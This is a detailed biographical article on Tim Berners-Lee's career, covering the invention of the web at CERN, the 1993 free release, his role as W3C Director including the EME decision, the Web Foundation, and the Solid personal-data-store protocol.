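# Tim Berners-Lee: his career from the CERN web proposal to W3C, Solid and Inrupt

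## From Oxford physics to a free World Wide Web, 1973–1993

Sir Tim Berners-Lee is the British computer scientist who invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva. He later founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the web's technical standards. He now works on Solid, a standard for personal data stores, and at Inrupt, a company he co-founded to build on Solid.

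The web is a body of documents that people reach over the internet, together with the rules for fetching and displaying them. The internet is the underlying network of connected computers, and it was about twenty years old when Berners-Lee proposed the web. Web documents are hypertext, meaning they contain links that a reader can follow to other texts. Ted Nelson, an American computing pioneer, coined the word "hypertext" in 1965, and several hypertext systems existed before the web.

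### Physics, printers and Enquire

Berners-Lee studied physics at The Queen's College, Oxford, from 1973 to 1976 and earned a first-class degree. As a student he built a computer from a processor chip, some logic gates and an old television, according to W3C's *Longer Biography*. He then spent two years at Plessey, a large British maker of telecommunications equipment, working on message relays, bar codes and transaction systems that ran across several machines. In 1978 he moved to D.G. Nash, where he wrote typesetting software for printers and a multitasking operating system.

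In June 1980, by then an independent consultant, he went to CERN on a six-month contract. The laboratory was replacing the control room of one of its accelerators with computers. The incoming programmers had to work out what software to write, what hardware it connected to and who was responsible for it. As he recalls in CERN's *Where the Web was born*, he wrote a program called Enquire to bring together facts from several documentation systems.

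Enquire stored short notes, or nodes. Each had a title, a type and a list of links to other nodes, which the user followed to move around. W3C's *A Little History of the World Wide Web* records that the links ran in both directions and had types of their own, so one note might "include" or "describe" another. Several people could share the program on one machine, but it did not work across a network. Two-Bit History's *Birth of the Web* (2018) says that when the contract ended, Berners-Lee gave his manager the program on a floppy disk, which somebody later lost.

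He spent 1981 to 1984 working on graphics and communications software at Image Computer Systems, a friend's company, and then returned to CERN on a fellowship. Peggie Rimmer, his supervisor there until 1990, remembers a laboratory full of incompatible minicomputers, operating systems, programming languages and network links. His main work was a remote procedure call system, which let a program on one computer use routines on another even if the two machines had nothing else in common. Rimmer also had him define how programs in the language FORTRAN should call a set of standard hardware routines, a chore he disliked. She thinks he saw its value only later, when he had to write standards for the web.

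He also missed Enquire, so he wrote a new version and used it to keep track of projects, people and equipment. A few colleagues learned to browse it on their own.

### The 1989 proposal

In March 1989 Berners-Lee circulated a paper, *Information Management*, to persuade CERN's management that the laboratory needed a hypertext system. He argued that CERN kept losing knowledge as people left, typically after two years. Often the information had been written down, but nobody could find it. A big reference book would not help, because experiments changed constantly, and each change meant hunting for the other parts and people it affected. Berners-Lee (1989) added that CERN was "a model in miniature" of problems the rest of the world would soon have.

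He then went through the usual remedies. Most systems of the time arranged information as a tree, with categories that branch into subcategories. A tree gives every item a unique name, but real subjects span more than one branch. His example was a help system in which the reader goes down five levels of menus, finds a reference to a different branch, and has to leave the system and start again. Online newsgroups had a similar fault, since a discussion would drift to a new topic while staying filed under the old one.

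Keywords fail for another reason. Two people rarely choose the same ones, so keywords help only those who already know the material. Berners-Lee proposed keeping keywords but making each one a node like any other, so that documents on the same topic would connect through it.

That left notes with free links between them, like a diagram of circles and arrows that can stand for anything. He had little evidence that this would work on a large scale, mostly his own experience with Enquire, and he conceded that hypertext systems had never had "seriously large-scale use". He answered this by proposing small "gateway" programs that would present CERN's existing databases, manuals and even its telephone book as if they were hypertext, so the system would have something worth reading from the start.

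The requirements followed from the kind of place CERN was:

- People had to be able to reach the system from remote machines over a network.
- Different types of computer had to get at the same data.
- Existing systems had to be able to link up without any central control or coordination.
- Users needed to add private links and notes of their own to public information.

Plain text on a basic terminal was enough, and graphics were optional. To let the system work on different machines, Berners-Lee separated the software that stores information from the software that displays it, with a fixed interface between the two. The web still has this division, with servers storing information and browsers displaying it.

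He set aside copyright enforcement and data security under the heading "Non requirements". He wrote that exchanging information mattered more at CERN than secrecy, and that existing file systems could protect data where necessary. This was a fair judgement about a physics laboratory, but less obviously so about a system that he expected the rest of the world to need.

In his proposal, Berners-Lee asked for just two people for 6 to 12 months. The first phase would mostly survey products already on the market. His only name for the system was "Mesh". His group leader, Mike Sendall, wrote "Vague but exciting" on his copy, which CERN's archive still holds.

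### The 1990 proposal and the first code

Berners-Lee received no official reaction for a year and resubmitted the paper in May 1990, again without success, according to Cybercultural's *1990*. He then asked Sendall for a NeXT computer, an advanced workstation from the company Steve Jobs had founded after leaving Apple. Sendall approved the purchase in September 1990 and told him, with a wink, that he would need to develop something with it. CERN had committees for new experiments but none for global hypertext systems, so he pursued the project as a trial of the new machine, alongside his ordinary duties.

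In October he began writing code and settled on the name "WorldWideWeb". Robert Cailliau, a Belgian systems engineer at CERN, joined him, and together they rewrote the proposal for management. In the new version, *WorldWideWeb* (Berners-Lee and Cailliau, 1990), they asked for four software engineers and a programmer, and proposed two phases of three months each. They budgeted 50k for workstations and another 30k for licences, visits and consultancy. They gave no currency for these sums, though they priced sample software licences in Swiss francs.

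In the first phase people would be able to read hypertext on almost any screen at CERN, and in the second they would be able to add their own links and documents. The plan also committed the project to providing its software free to anyone, two and a half years before CERN gave up its rights to the software.

The position on privacy had become firmer since 1989. Berners-Lee and Cailliau ruled out any sophisticated system for authorising users over the network. Data would be readable either by the whole world or only on a single file system, so a researcher could not, for instance, share a document with only six named colleagues in other countries. Ari Luotonen added access authorisation to CERN's server software in July 1993. Much later, Solid would let people set access rules for their own data.

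By the end of 1990 Berners-Lee had a working browser, also called WorldWideWeb, and a working server. The browser was also an editor, so a user could change a page or create a link while reading. The server ran on the NeXT machine in his office, which was labelled by hand in red ink "DO NOT POWER IT DOWN!!", according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*.

Hardly anyone had a NeXT, so Nicola Pellow, a student on a work placement, wrote the line-mode browser, which showed plain text and could run on nearly any computer. Another colleague, Bernd Pollermann, helped connect the web to an index of documents on CERN's mainframe. But phone numbers were what drew people to the web. Physicists mostly logged in to the mainframe to look them up, and Berners-Lee suspects that for years many of them used the web for nothing else.

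### One click, from browser to server and back

The web rests on three things that Berners-Lee specified: the URL, HTTP and HTML. A URL is the address of a page, HTTP is the set of rules by which a browser requests it, and HTML is the format in which its author writes it. All three come into play when a reader clicks on a link. In the original version, which Berners-Lee described in a short technical note, the click set off these steps:

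1. The browser takes the URL stored behind the highlighted words. It names the protocol (HTTP), the machine that holds the document, and the document's location on that machine.
2. The browser finds that machine on the network and opens a connection to it. Unless the URL gives another number, it connects to port 80. A port is a numbered channel that keeps one service on a machine apart from the others.
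3. The browser sends a single line: the word GET, a space, and the document's location. For the first web page that line was `GET /hypertext/WWW/TheProject.html`.
4. The server sends back the document in HTML, which is text with marks that show what is a heading, what is a link and so on. It then closes the connection, and the closing marks the end of the document.
5. The browser turns the marks into a layout that suits the reader's screen. The new page has links of its own, and the process can begin again.

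Today's browsers still look up the server's address, send an HTTP request and receive a reply, as described in MDN's *How the web works*, a guide for web developers. In the much cruder original version, the server sent error messages as ordinary pages, which the browser could not distinguish from the document the reader wanted.

The server did not have to keep any record of a request after the connection closed. It also needed no information about other servers, because each link contained everything required to find its target. Anyone could therefore set up a server and link to any other without permission or central registration, which met the 1989 requirement for no central control.

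The web gave up Enquire's two-way links, which were possible because all of Enquire's notes sat in one database. A web link exists only in the page where it starts, so the owner of the target page gets no notice of it, and the link breaks if the target moves.

### Finding users outside CERN

Berners-Lee released the software on some of CERN's central machines in March 1991 and announced it to internet newsgroups in August. The first American server followed in December, at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, another physics laboratory. Hypertext specialists were unenthusiastic. Berners-Lee's timeline, *How It All Started* (2004), shows that the field's main conference that year accepted his paper only as a poster.

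CERN's small team could not write a browser for every kind of computer, so Berners-Lee appealed over the internet for help. Students in Helsinki produced Erwise, and Pei Wei, a student in California, wrote Viola. Cailliau began a browser for the Macintosh and Pellow finished it. Early in 1993, Marc Andreessen and Eric Bina at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois released Mosaic. It was easy to use and displayed pictures within the text of a page. By September it ran on Windows PCs and Macintoshes as well as research workstations.

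As the web spread, it lost some of its early support for writing. The 1990 plan had treated writing as half of the project, and the NeXT browser let users write as well as read. But Berners-Lee (1998), in *The World Wide Web*, admitted that very few people yet had intuitive tools for creating hypertext.

### Gopher's fees and the release of 30 April 1993

For most of this time the web was smaller than its rival, Gopher, which programmers at the University of Minnesota had released in April 1991. Gopher showed the internet as numbered menus, and picking an item opened a document or another menu. It was simple to learn and install. In March 1992 both teams presented their systems at an engineering meeting in San Diego, and Berners-Lee suggested combining them. Mark McCahill, who led the Gopher team, looked at the web and declined, as he told MinnPost for *The rise and fall of the Gopher protocol*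 (2016).

In February 1993 the university announced licence fees for Gopher. Non-commercial use stayed free, but for-profit users would pay hundreds or thousands of dollars, depending on the business. The team had only six members, no extra funding and a growing number of requests, so asking companies to contribute was understandable. But volunteers had given code to Gopher believing it was a shared project, and many felt betrayed. Franks (1993), a mathematician at Northwestern University, complained in a message titled *This is a golden oportunity for the WWW people* that scholarly journals could not afford 7.5% of their gross receipts plus $5,000 a year. He had hoped future scholarly journals would be published on Gopher, and now thought they might be published on the web instead.

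The timing made it worse, because Minnesota was charging for business use just as businesses were arriving. In March 1993, a new interpretation of the internet's usage policy allowed commercial traffic.

CERN could have gone the same way. It owned the rights, so the decision not to patent was not Berners-Lee's alone, although popular accounts such as Mukherjee's *Today I learned why Tim Berners-Lee chose not to patent* (2026) say he decided against it for fear of putting people off. In *Twenty years of a free and open www*, Cailliau recalls that in 1992 the two of them considered charging a royalty on every installation, or buying the rights for a lump sum and starting a company. Cailliau rather favoured the company, and when Berners-Lee asked whether he wanted to be rich, he answered that it would help.

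Berners-Lee and Cailliau had several reasons not to sell the web. They had only a few standards and some unpolished programs, none of which looked patentable. They would have had to compete with established information networks, and few people outside universities had heard of the internet. Users had also just reacted badly to fees for Gopher. The pair decided to make the web freely available, as CERN traditionally did with its technology, and Cailliau spent about six months working with the Legal Service to put that decision into a document.

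According to CERN, Berners-Lee urged management to free the web immediately after Minnesota's announcement. If Cailliau's figure of six months is right, this account is incomplete, because the announcement came less than three months before the signing. The History of the Web's *The web's most important decision* offers a version that fits both accounts. It reports that Berners-Lee was already discussing an open-source licence with CERN, and that after the Gopher news he asked for no restrictions at all. If so, Minnesota's fees changed the terms of the release and probably made it more urgent, but the idea of giving the web away came earlier.

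Two CERN directors, Walter Hoogland and Helmut Weber, signed the declaration on 30 April 1993. It covered the line-mode browser, the server and the library of common code that other programmers could build on. CERN gave up all its intellectual property rights in them and allowed anyone to use, copy, change or redistribute the code. A week later, Berners-Lee announced this to internet mailing lists in *World-Wide Web Software Put Into Public Domain* (1993), noting that the declaration set no precedent for other CERN software. His memoir, quoted in Scientific American's *The World Wide Web Became Free 20 Years Ago Today*, gives his reaction to the declaration as "Whew!" People had been stopping him in corridors at technical meetings with worries about licensing.

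Because CERN had given up every right to the code, a company could alter it and sell the result as closed software. CERN therefore released the next version of its server under a licence in November 1994, as its *Licensing the Web* explains. CERN kept the copyright and gave everyone a permanent right to use and modify the program for free.

### How fast the web grew, and why

Most of the figures for 1992 and 1993 come from W3C's history. The traffic shares for January and June come from Lee's *Where Have all the Gophers Gone?*, an academic study of the two systems. The May server count comes from Berners-Lee's announcement, and the last one is CERN's. Traffic here means traffic on the main American research network, which the National Science Foundation funded.

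| Date | Known web servers | Web's share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| November 1992 | 26 | – |
| January 1993 | about 50 | 0.002% |
| March 1993 | – | 0.1% |
| May 1993 | more than 70 | – |
| June 1993 | – | 0.25% |
| September 1993 | – | 1% |
| October 1993 | more than 200 | – |
| Late 1993 | more than 500 | – |

The release did not start the web's boom. In the table, the web's share of traffic rises about fiftyfold between January and March, before CERN had signed anything and just as the first version of Mosaic came out. The sources may have measured traffic differently, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the order of events is clear enough. This complicates the claims of Berners-Lee, who has said that without the release the web would have been one more commercial system among many, and Hoogland, who called it the source of the web's success.

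The fees did not stop Gopher's growth at once. Its traffic grew by 997% in 1993, while web traffic grew by 341,634% from almost nothing. Lee counts 6,958 known Gopher servers in April 1994, and the web had just over 1,500 servers two months later. Gopher's traffic did not begin to fall until after the middle of that year. However, Bob Alberti, one of Gopher's programmers, told MinnPost that the licence "socially killed" it, and Cailliau remembers its use stagnating.

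People commonly attribute Gopher's decline to differences in the software. Gopher kept its links in separate menu files, which server operators had to maintain, whereas a web author could put a link in the middle of a sentence. Mosaic had pictures and a back button. It could also open Gopher's documents, so Gopher users lost nothing by switching. But Lee warns against treating the outcome as inevitable, because the early text-based web was not obviously better than Gopher. Lee also considers "mind share", the hold a product has on people's attention.

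The free release probably mattered most to people deciding where to put their effort, such as programmers choosing which system to write for or companies choosing where to publish. They could see that one system's owner had begun to charge, while the other's had given up the power to do so. This advantage would build up over years and would not show in the traffic for spring 1993.

Daily page requests to the first server rose from 100 in August 1991 to 1,000 a year later and 10,000 the year after that. As industry began to notice the web, Berners-Lee came under pressure to define how it should develop, and in 1994 he left CERN for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to found W3C.

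## W3C, university posts, honours and the Web Foundation, 1994–2024

### From CERN to MIT

Berners-Lee and Cailliau first wanted CERN to lead the web's development. Wenninger (2013), then a CERN manager, recalls in *An eye-witness report on how the WWW came about* that they estimated this would take some 35 posts for software developers. CERN's member states were pressing it to cut staff costs and free money for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), its planned accelerator, so management refused. Cailliau had been asking the European Union for funds since 1992 or 1993. Wenninger also approached a European commissioner and the German post office, without success. He blames the national monopolies that still ran Europe's information networks.

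Companies were investing in the web and wanted somebody neutral to keep it from splitting into incompatible versions. If every browser maker added its own features, a page written for one browser might fail in another. Berners-Lee proposed a consortium at a workshop, where most people liked the idea but disagreed about how formal the consortium should be, according to The History of the Web's *Opening up the web*.

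Berners-Lee's move to MIT began with a conversation on a bus during a 1993 seminar in Newcastle, when David Gifford, an MIT professor, suggested that he contact Michael Dertouzos, the director of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. W3C dates the conversation to September in its history of the web and to November in a 2005 timeline. Berners-Lee and Dertouzos met in Zurich in February 1994.

Dertouzos's laboratory had already hosted a similar body for six years, a consortium for X Windows, a system for displaying windows on workstation screens. The laboratory had spun the consortium off as an independent non-profit that January. MIT also offered Berners-Lee a director's post. He asked Wenninger whether CERN could do the same, and Wenninger told him to think of his career and accept MIT's offer.

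MIT and the European Union announced the joint MIT–CERN project in July 1994, according to MIT News' *MIT, CERN to cooperate on improving World Wide Web*. Berners-Lee founded W3C at MIT on 1 October 1994 and became its Director. The European Commission and DARPA, the American defence research agency, supported it, according to CERN's *Tim Berners-Lee founds the World Wide Web Consortium*. Berners-Lee described its task in MIT News' *LCS announces Web industry consortium* as keeping up the pace of progress "without creeping incompatibilities".

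CERN was supposed to run the European half of W3C. But on 16 December 1994, two days after the consortium's first meeting, CERN's Council approved the LHC on a strict budget, and CERN gave up web development as a result. INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, took over its role and became W3C's European host in April 1995. Berners-Lee had settled his own departure by July 1994, before the LHC was approved, though the same shortage of money lay behind both his departure and CERN's withdrawal.

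Mike Sendall, who had approved the NeXT purchase in 1990, gave Tech Monitor another reason. He said the web now interested many people besides physicists, and running it no longer matched CERN's mission. He was not worried about losing control, since CERN already used plenty of standards it did not define.

### How W3C makes a standard

W3C's members are organisations, such as companies, universities and campaign groups. Individuals cannot join, though W3C lets some take part in its groups as "invited experts". Members pay an annual fee that depends on their type, revenue and location. W3C's *Membership Fees* gives examples from April 2026: $1,905 for a small company in India, $7,900 for an American non-profit and €59,500 for a large French company. Membership fees cover well over half of W3C's operating costs. W3C had 331 members in March 2026, according to Wikipedia's *World Wide Web Consortium*,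 compared with the "more than 400" it reported in early 2023.

Engineers from member organisations write each standard in a working group with W3C's staff. The group publishes a first draft, collects comments and revises it, often several times. When the design has settled, the draft becomes a Candidate Recommendation. The group then has to show that people can build the standard and that separate implementations work together (W3C, 2014). Next, the document goes to the Advisory Committee, which has one representative from each member. If there is enough support, W3C publishes it as a Recommendation. For many years, a document also had to pass through a Proposed Recommendation stage just before this, but W3C has since dropped that stage as a needless delay, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*.

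Nobody has to follow a Recommendation. W3C depends on browser makers choosing to adopt what they helped to write.

Patents threatened this arrangement. A company could help design a standard, wait until everyone used it and then demand payment for a patent that covered it. In May 2003 W3C adopted a policy to prevent this. Companies that join a working group must agree to license, free of charge, any patents essential to the resulting standard. They can exclude a particular patent through a set procedure, and members must disclose relevant patents they know of. Cover Pages (2003) lists these rules and a process for dealing with any patent found later that nobody has agreed to license freely.

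The policy won more support from members than any Recommendation in recent years, according to ERCIM's *News from W3C*. Berners-Lee presented it as a continuation of CERN's free release of the web ten years earlier. It went further by binding companies that might otherwise have charged for their rights, whereas CERN could give away only its own.

W3C sought consensus, but Berners-Lee, as Director, made the final decision. He could refuse to advance a document or send it back to an earlier stage, as set out in W3C's *Recommendation Track Process draft proposal*. He also ruled on members' formal objections. He held this power for almost 29 years, and its most disputed use came in 2017.

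### Copy protection for web video

Film companies encrypt the films they put online so that only approved software can play them, a form of copy protection called digital rights management (DRM). Viewers used to need a plug-in, a separate program that ran inside the browser, to watch them. In February 2012 several W3C members proposed a replacement, Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), and Berners-Lee ruled in September 2013 that the work was within W3C's scope, according to W3C (2016).

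EME is a standard set of commands that lets a web page work with decryption software, called a content decryption module. When a viewer starts an encrypted film, the page passes a request from the module to a licence server. The server returns a key, which the module uses to unlock the film. EME standardises this exchange but leaves the module to the companies that make it, and they usually keep its inner workings secret.

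Berners-Lee explained his support for Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) in *On EME in HTML5*, a W3C blog post from early 2017. He argued that W3C could not forbid anything. If it refused to work on EME, he wrote, browser makers would develop it elsewhere, or film companies would move their audiences to apps and set-top boxes. He preferred to keep films on the web, where people could link to them and discuss them.

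He also thought viewers would be safer. A browser can run the decryption software in a "sandbox", a closed-off area that limits what the software can reach. To make the point, he compared what a publisher learns about the viewer:

- From a DVD, it learns nothing about whether or how often the person watches.
- With EME, it learns that the person unlocked the film, and the browser can stop the decryption software from sending more. The page may also track the viewer, but outsiders can detect that.
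- Through a phone app, it can record exactly which parts the person watches and where, and may get access to other data such as a calendar.
- Through its own set-top box or console, it controls all the information about viewing but cannot spy on the person's computer.

He acknowledged that the comparison has a weak point, because the EME standard does not specify how far the sandbox must protect the user. Firefox and Chrome chose to use a sandbox.

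He openly acknowledged the faults of DRM in general. It stops people from making backups or using extracts in ways that copyright law allows, and the software is a security risk. Films might also become unreadable in a few decades, so he suggested that publishers be required to deposit unencrypted copies with major libraries. He was particularly critical of section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that penalises people for getting round copy protection. It puts security researchers in legal danger for exposing flaws in DRM systems.

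The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group and W3C member, based its argument on that law. It had formally objected to EME, but then offered to accept the standard if members signed a covenant to use DRM laws only against people they also had another legal claim against, such as copyright infringement. This would have let film companies sue pirates, but not someone who had only broken the encryption to study a security flaw.

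EFF argued that without the covenant, the benefits Berners-Lee expected would not appear. It reasoned that a sandbox protects privacy only if independent researchers can test it and publish what they find. EFF also cited software that scans films for flashing lights and warns viewers with epilepsy. Such software could check Netflix's whole catalogue, which volunteers could not do by hand, if its developers were allowed to bypass the encryption.

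W3C replied that an overwhelming majority of participants had rejected the covenant. EFF complained that nobody had put the question to the full membership. In his post, Berners-Lee said that EME gave W3C too little leverage to insist on the covenant, and that the companies in the working group were not the ones most likely to sue.

On 6 July 2017 he approved EME. InfoQ (2017) quotes his judgement that it "remains a better alternative for users than other platforms". He overrode every objection from members, and EFF lodged what it describes as the first appeal against the Director in W3C's history. The members then voted:

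| Vote on the Director's decision | Members |
|---|---|
| In favour | 108 |
| Against | 57 |
| Abstained | 20 |

About 58% of those voting supported him, but fewer than half of W3C's more than 400 members took part. W3C (2017) published EME as a Recommendation on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day. In its resignation letter, EFF accused W3C of giving browsers used by billions of people a component that nobody could legally audit.

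Berners-Lee's claim that W3C could not stop DRM was well founded, since the major browser makers had already adopted EME by the time it became a standard. But the claim answered only people who wanted W3C to reject DRM altogether, and EFF had offered not to block EME in exchange for a covenant. His only argument against the covenant was the one about leverage, which is harder to judge because W3C never made its approval of EME depend on a covenant. Jeff Jaffe, then W3C's chief executive, wrote in W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate* that the critics' complaints had led the working group to improve security, privacy and accessibility.

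### W3C without a Director

W3C was not a legal entity for its first 28 years. Universities and research institutes hosted it jointly: MIT, INRIA (later succeeded by ERCIM as the European host), Keio University in Japan from 1996 and Beihang University in China from 2013. MIT News' *World Wide Web Consortium is now a public-interest nonprofit organization* describes how this network grew.

W3C announced in June 2022 that it would incorporate as an American non-profit (W3C, 2022), and the new organisation began work in January 2023. Members hold a majority on its board, and it must publish its accounts. Berners-Lee received a permanent seat on the board, according to W3C (2023).

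His powers as Director took longer to replace. W3C's Advisory Board ran a project called "Director-free", which W3C attributed to his retirement and a wish for more community-led governance. In a trial lasting about two years, a new body, the W3C Council, handled formal objections on his behalf. The Council consists of the Advisory Board, the chief executive and the Technical Architecture Group, which advises on the web's overall design.

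The new rules took effect on 12 June 2023 and abolished the post of Director. They gave the Council the authority to settle formal objections (W3C, 2023), so a group, not one person, would now decide a dispute like the one over EME. Of the 42 members who reviewed the rules, 39 supported them, including six who suggested changes. Berners-Lee announced the result in a message forwarded by W3C's head of communications (Mercier, 2023). He wrote that the change made official his withdrawal from direct involvement, which had been under way for years. He signed as Founder, Emeritus Director and Honorary Member of the Board. He also remains a life member of the Technical Architecture Group.

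### University chairs and honours

Berners-Lee joined MIT in 1994 as a research scientist. In 1999 he became the first holder of its 3Com Founders chair, and in 2008 MIT made him 3Com Founders Professor of Engineering. His research group at MIT later began Solid. He is now an emeritus professor there.

In December 2004 he also took a chair in computer science at the University of Southampton. He and his colleagues there Wendy Hall and Nigel Shadbolt promoted "web science", the study of the web as a social system as well as a technical one. In 2016 he returned to Oxford as a professor of computer science.

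The British government announced Berners-Lee's knighthood at the end of 2003, and the Queen made him a Knight Commander of the Order of the British Empire (KBE) in 2004, which is why he is called Sir Tim. W3C says the honour was for "services to the global development of the Internet". That wording is loose, since he invented the web rather than the internet, though the web did bring much of the public onto the internet.

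On 4 April 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main international society for computer scientists, named Berners-Lee the winner of the 2016 Turing Award, an annual prize often called the Nobel Prize of computing. It honoured him for inventing the web and the first browser, and for the "fundamental protocols and algorithms allowing the Web to scale". The quoted phrase refers to design choices such as links that need no central register. He approved EME three months later.

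In 2007 he also received the Order of Merit, whose members the British monarch chooses personally. In 2013 he shared the first Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering with Marc Andreessen and three internet pioneers, Vinton Cerf, Robert Kahn and Louis Pouzin.

### Open data and the Web Foundation

In June 2009 the prime minister, Gordon Brown, announced that Berners-Lee would help the British government publish more of its data online. Berners-Lee later sat on the board that oversaw this work, and in 2012 he and Shadbolt founded the Open Data Institute in London. Berners-Lee is the institute's president. It encourages organisations to publish data that anyone can use, and it now also looks after Solid.

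Berners-Lee also founded the World Wide Web Foundation, with Rosemary Leith. It dealt with who could use the web and on what terms, while W3C dealt with how the web worked. Just over 20% of the world's population was online in 2009, and the founders saw no other significant organisation working on access and affordability. The foundation carried out research, lobbied governments and ran projects such as Women's Rights Online and the Open Data Barometer, which compared how well governments published and used open data.

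The Web Foundation's best-known campaign began in 2018, when Berners-Lee called for a "Magna Carta" for the web to deal with problems such as hatred, state hacking and disinformation. This led to the Contract for the Web, which he presented at a United Nations internet meeting in Berlin in November 2019. It has nine principles, three each for governments, companies and citizens. For example, governments should make sure that everyone can connect, and companies should respect people's privacy.

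The German government had backed the idea a year earlier. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and other partners drew on some of the contract's principles for their Declaration for the Future of the Internet, according to heise online's *Fight against data silos*. Neither document was binding, and companies could sign the contract without changing how they made money.

The foundation closed at the end of September 2024. In a letter dated 27 September (Web Foundation, 2024), Berners-Lee and Leith wrote that nearly 70% of the world was now online and that many other organisations were defending users' rights. They credited the foundation with helping to improve access for "hundreds of millions of people", but gave no figures separating its effect from other causes.

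In their letter, the founders wrote that the threats to the web had grown, because social media's main business model had turned users' data into a commodity and concentrated power in a few hands. They had decided that Berners-Lee could do most about this by working on Solid and other decentralised systems, so the board closed the foundation to let him concentrate on them. TechRadar put "mission accomplished" in its headline, but the letter does not contain that phrase and is less cheerful. W3C's *Tim Berners-Lee*, his official short biography, still lists him as a director of the foundation, although it also mentions the book he published a year after the closure.

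## Solid: a standard for personal data stores, 1999–2026

Berners-Lee's main complaint about today's web is that each service keeps its own copy of a person's data. A bank has someone's payments, a phone company their step counts and a social network their photographs. The person can't easily combine these records or take them to a competitor. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2020), he called such services silos, each handling "one vertical slice of life". He argued that users miss what they could learn by connecting the data, while the services exploit it and the public grows more suspicious.

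Solid, his attempt to reverse this, is an open standard for keeping a person's data in a personal online data store, or pod. The owner decides which applications can read and write data in the pod.

### From the Semantic Web to Solid

Solid grew out of the Semantic Web, Berners-Lee's plan for a web of data that programs could combine. The Semantic Web's basic format is the Resource Description Framework (RDF), which breaks information into three-part statements: a thing, a relation, and a value or another thing. "This person has the family name Garcia" is one such statement. Things and relations have web addresses. If two databases use the same address for a person, a program can merge their data about her. Data in this form is called linked data.

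DARPA began funding Semantic Web work by Berners-Lee's group at MIT in 2000. From 1999, browsers let an open page exchange data with a server without reloading, so an application could run in the browser and use the server only for storage. In W3C's *A Short History of the Solid Protocol*, written in 2023, Berners-Lee recalls that the group responded by building Tabulator, a program for exploring linked data. The first paper on Tabulator appeared in 2006, and a second, on writing data as well as reading it, followed in 2007.

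Berners-Lee had originally planned for people to write to the web as well as read it. In August 2009 he returned to this idea in two notes, "Read-Write Linked Data" and "Socially Aware Cloud Storage", which responded to the data silos of social networks. He wanted users to be able to edit any data they could read and had permission to change. According to the University of Oxford, the benefits he listed that year included the ability to revoke an application's access.

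All this required access control, which Berners-Lee had left out of the web in 1989 and 1990. W3C's website already stored separate permissions for each item in a database. The Tabulator team more or less copied that system but kept the permissions in RDF files. He had proposed a general scheme of this kind in May 2009, and the community developed it into Web Access Control (WAC), according to Ecosyste.ms' *Web Access Control (WAC)*.

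The Qatar Computing Research Institute then joined the project and helped fund it. During this collaboration, the researcher Sandro Hawke came up with the name "Solid", from "Social Linked Data". In April 2016 Hawke, Berners-Lee and six co-authors published a short paper demonstrating Solid as a platform for social web applications.

In 2015 the Solid team asked Mastercard Labs to fund a company. Mastercard's engineers examined the technology at length and concluded that the specifications and code needed more work, so Mastercard paid for two more years of research instead. The company, Inrupt, was founded in 2017.

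### How an application uses a pod

On his official biography page at W3C, Solid adds three features that the original web lacked: a single login for every site, access control that works everywhere, and a common way for any application to store data in any location. The rules are in Solid Project's *Solid Protocol*, which builds on ordinary HTTP. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The person gives the application their WebID, a web address that stands for them. The application fetches it and gets a profile in RDF, which names the person's login service and usually the address of their pod.
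2. The application sends the person to the login service. Once they have logged in, the service issues a token, a piece of signed data that proves who they are.
3. The application sends a request to the pod's server with the token. Every item in the pod has its own URL and sits in a container, much like a file in a folder. GET reads an item, PUT or POST creates one, PATCH changes part of one and DELETE removes it.
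4. The server checks the token and the access rules for that item. If the rules allow the request, the server carries it out. Otherwise it returns an error.

Under WAC, the rules for an item are in a separate file linked to it. The W3C Solid Community Group's *Web Access Control* (2022) defines four kinds of permission: read, write, append and control. Append lets someone add information without removing any, and control lets them change the rules. An item with no rules of its own inherits those of its container.

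Several applications may edit the same item, so a PATCH request can include conditions. In the protocol's example, an application asks the server to find the person whose family name is Garcia, delete the given name Claudia and insert Alex. If the document contains two Garcias, the server must reject the request.

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading data on another, so that a malicious page can't read a visitor's bank details. Solid applications need to read data across sites, with permission, so pod servers turn off this protection for every site that requests their data and rely on their own access rules to block unauthorised requests.

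### Sharing a running log, and taking it back

Suppose Alice keeps a log of her runs in her pod. She signs in to a fitness app with her WebID and lets it read the log. The app can chart her training, but it can't change the log or open the medical records she keeps in another container.

She then tries a second app, which plans routes, and gives it permission to read the same log. She doesn't have to export anything. When she records a new run, both apps can fetch it from the same place.

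A month later she stops using the fitness app and removes its permission. The server refuses the app's next request. The log stays where it was, and the route planner still works.

For this to work, the rules have to distinguish between the apps, since Alice is the user in both cases. WAC can do this by listing an app's origin, the web address from which the browser loaded it. According to W3C, both the user and the origin then need permission. But the origin was never meant to identify an app, and software running outside a browser can send a false one. The Solid Project's *Access Control Policy (ACP)* describes alternative rules that can name the person, the app and the login service together, which suits Alice's case better.

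The route planner also has to find the log and understand it. Both apps need to use the same RDF terms for distance, date and time. *Solid26*, a draft guide for developers from the W3C Solid Community Group, lists five terms that an app might try just to find a person's full name. Developers also use many methods for locating data inside a pod, so Alice's two apps would work together only if their makers had chosen compatible methods.

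Revoking an app's access does not delete copies it has already made. While the fitness app had permission, it could have saved the whole log on its own server, and Alice's change would not affect that copy. Berners-Lee and four other speakers took questions about this at a webinar in July 2026. The EDM Association, an industry body for data management, published written answers in *One copy of the truth* (2026), which acknowledges that "there is no technical prevention of copying".

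The panel proposed a legal remedy in which Alice and the company could record their terms in the Open Digital Rights Language, a format that programs can read. The terms might require the company to delete her data after six months, and an automatic record of what she shared could later serve as evidence. The panel argued that a company selling her data to advertisers would then be breaking a specific agreement, whereas today it can point to long terms and conditions that she had to accept in full. This would strengthen her position in a dispute, but she would still have to discover the misuse, and she cannot see the company's private copy.

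### Versions, stewards and a W3C standard

In October 2018 the developer Melvin Carvalho proposed a W3C community group for Solid. Community groups can publish specifications under W3C's name, but these specifications are not W3C standards. Community group members also make weaker patent commitments than members of the working groups that write W3C's standards, called Recommendations.

The W3C Solid Community Group (2021) released version 0.9.0 of the Solid Protocol on 17 December 2021. Version 0.10.0 followed on 31 December 2022 and version 0.11.0 on 12 May 2024. Berners-Lee was an editor of all three.

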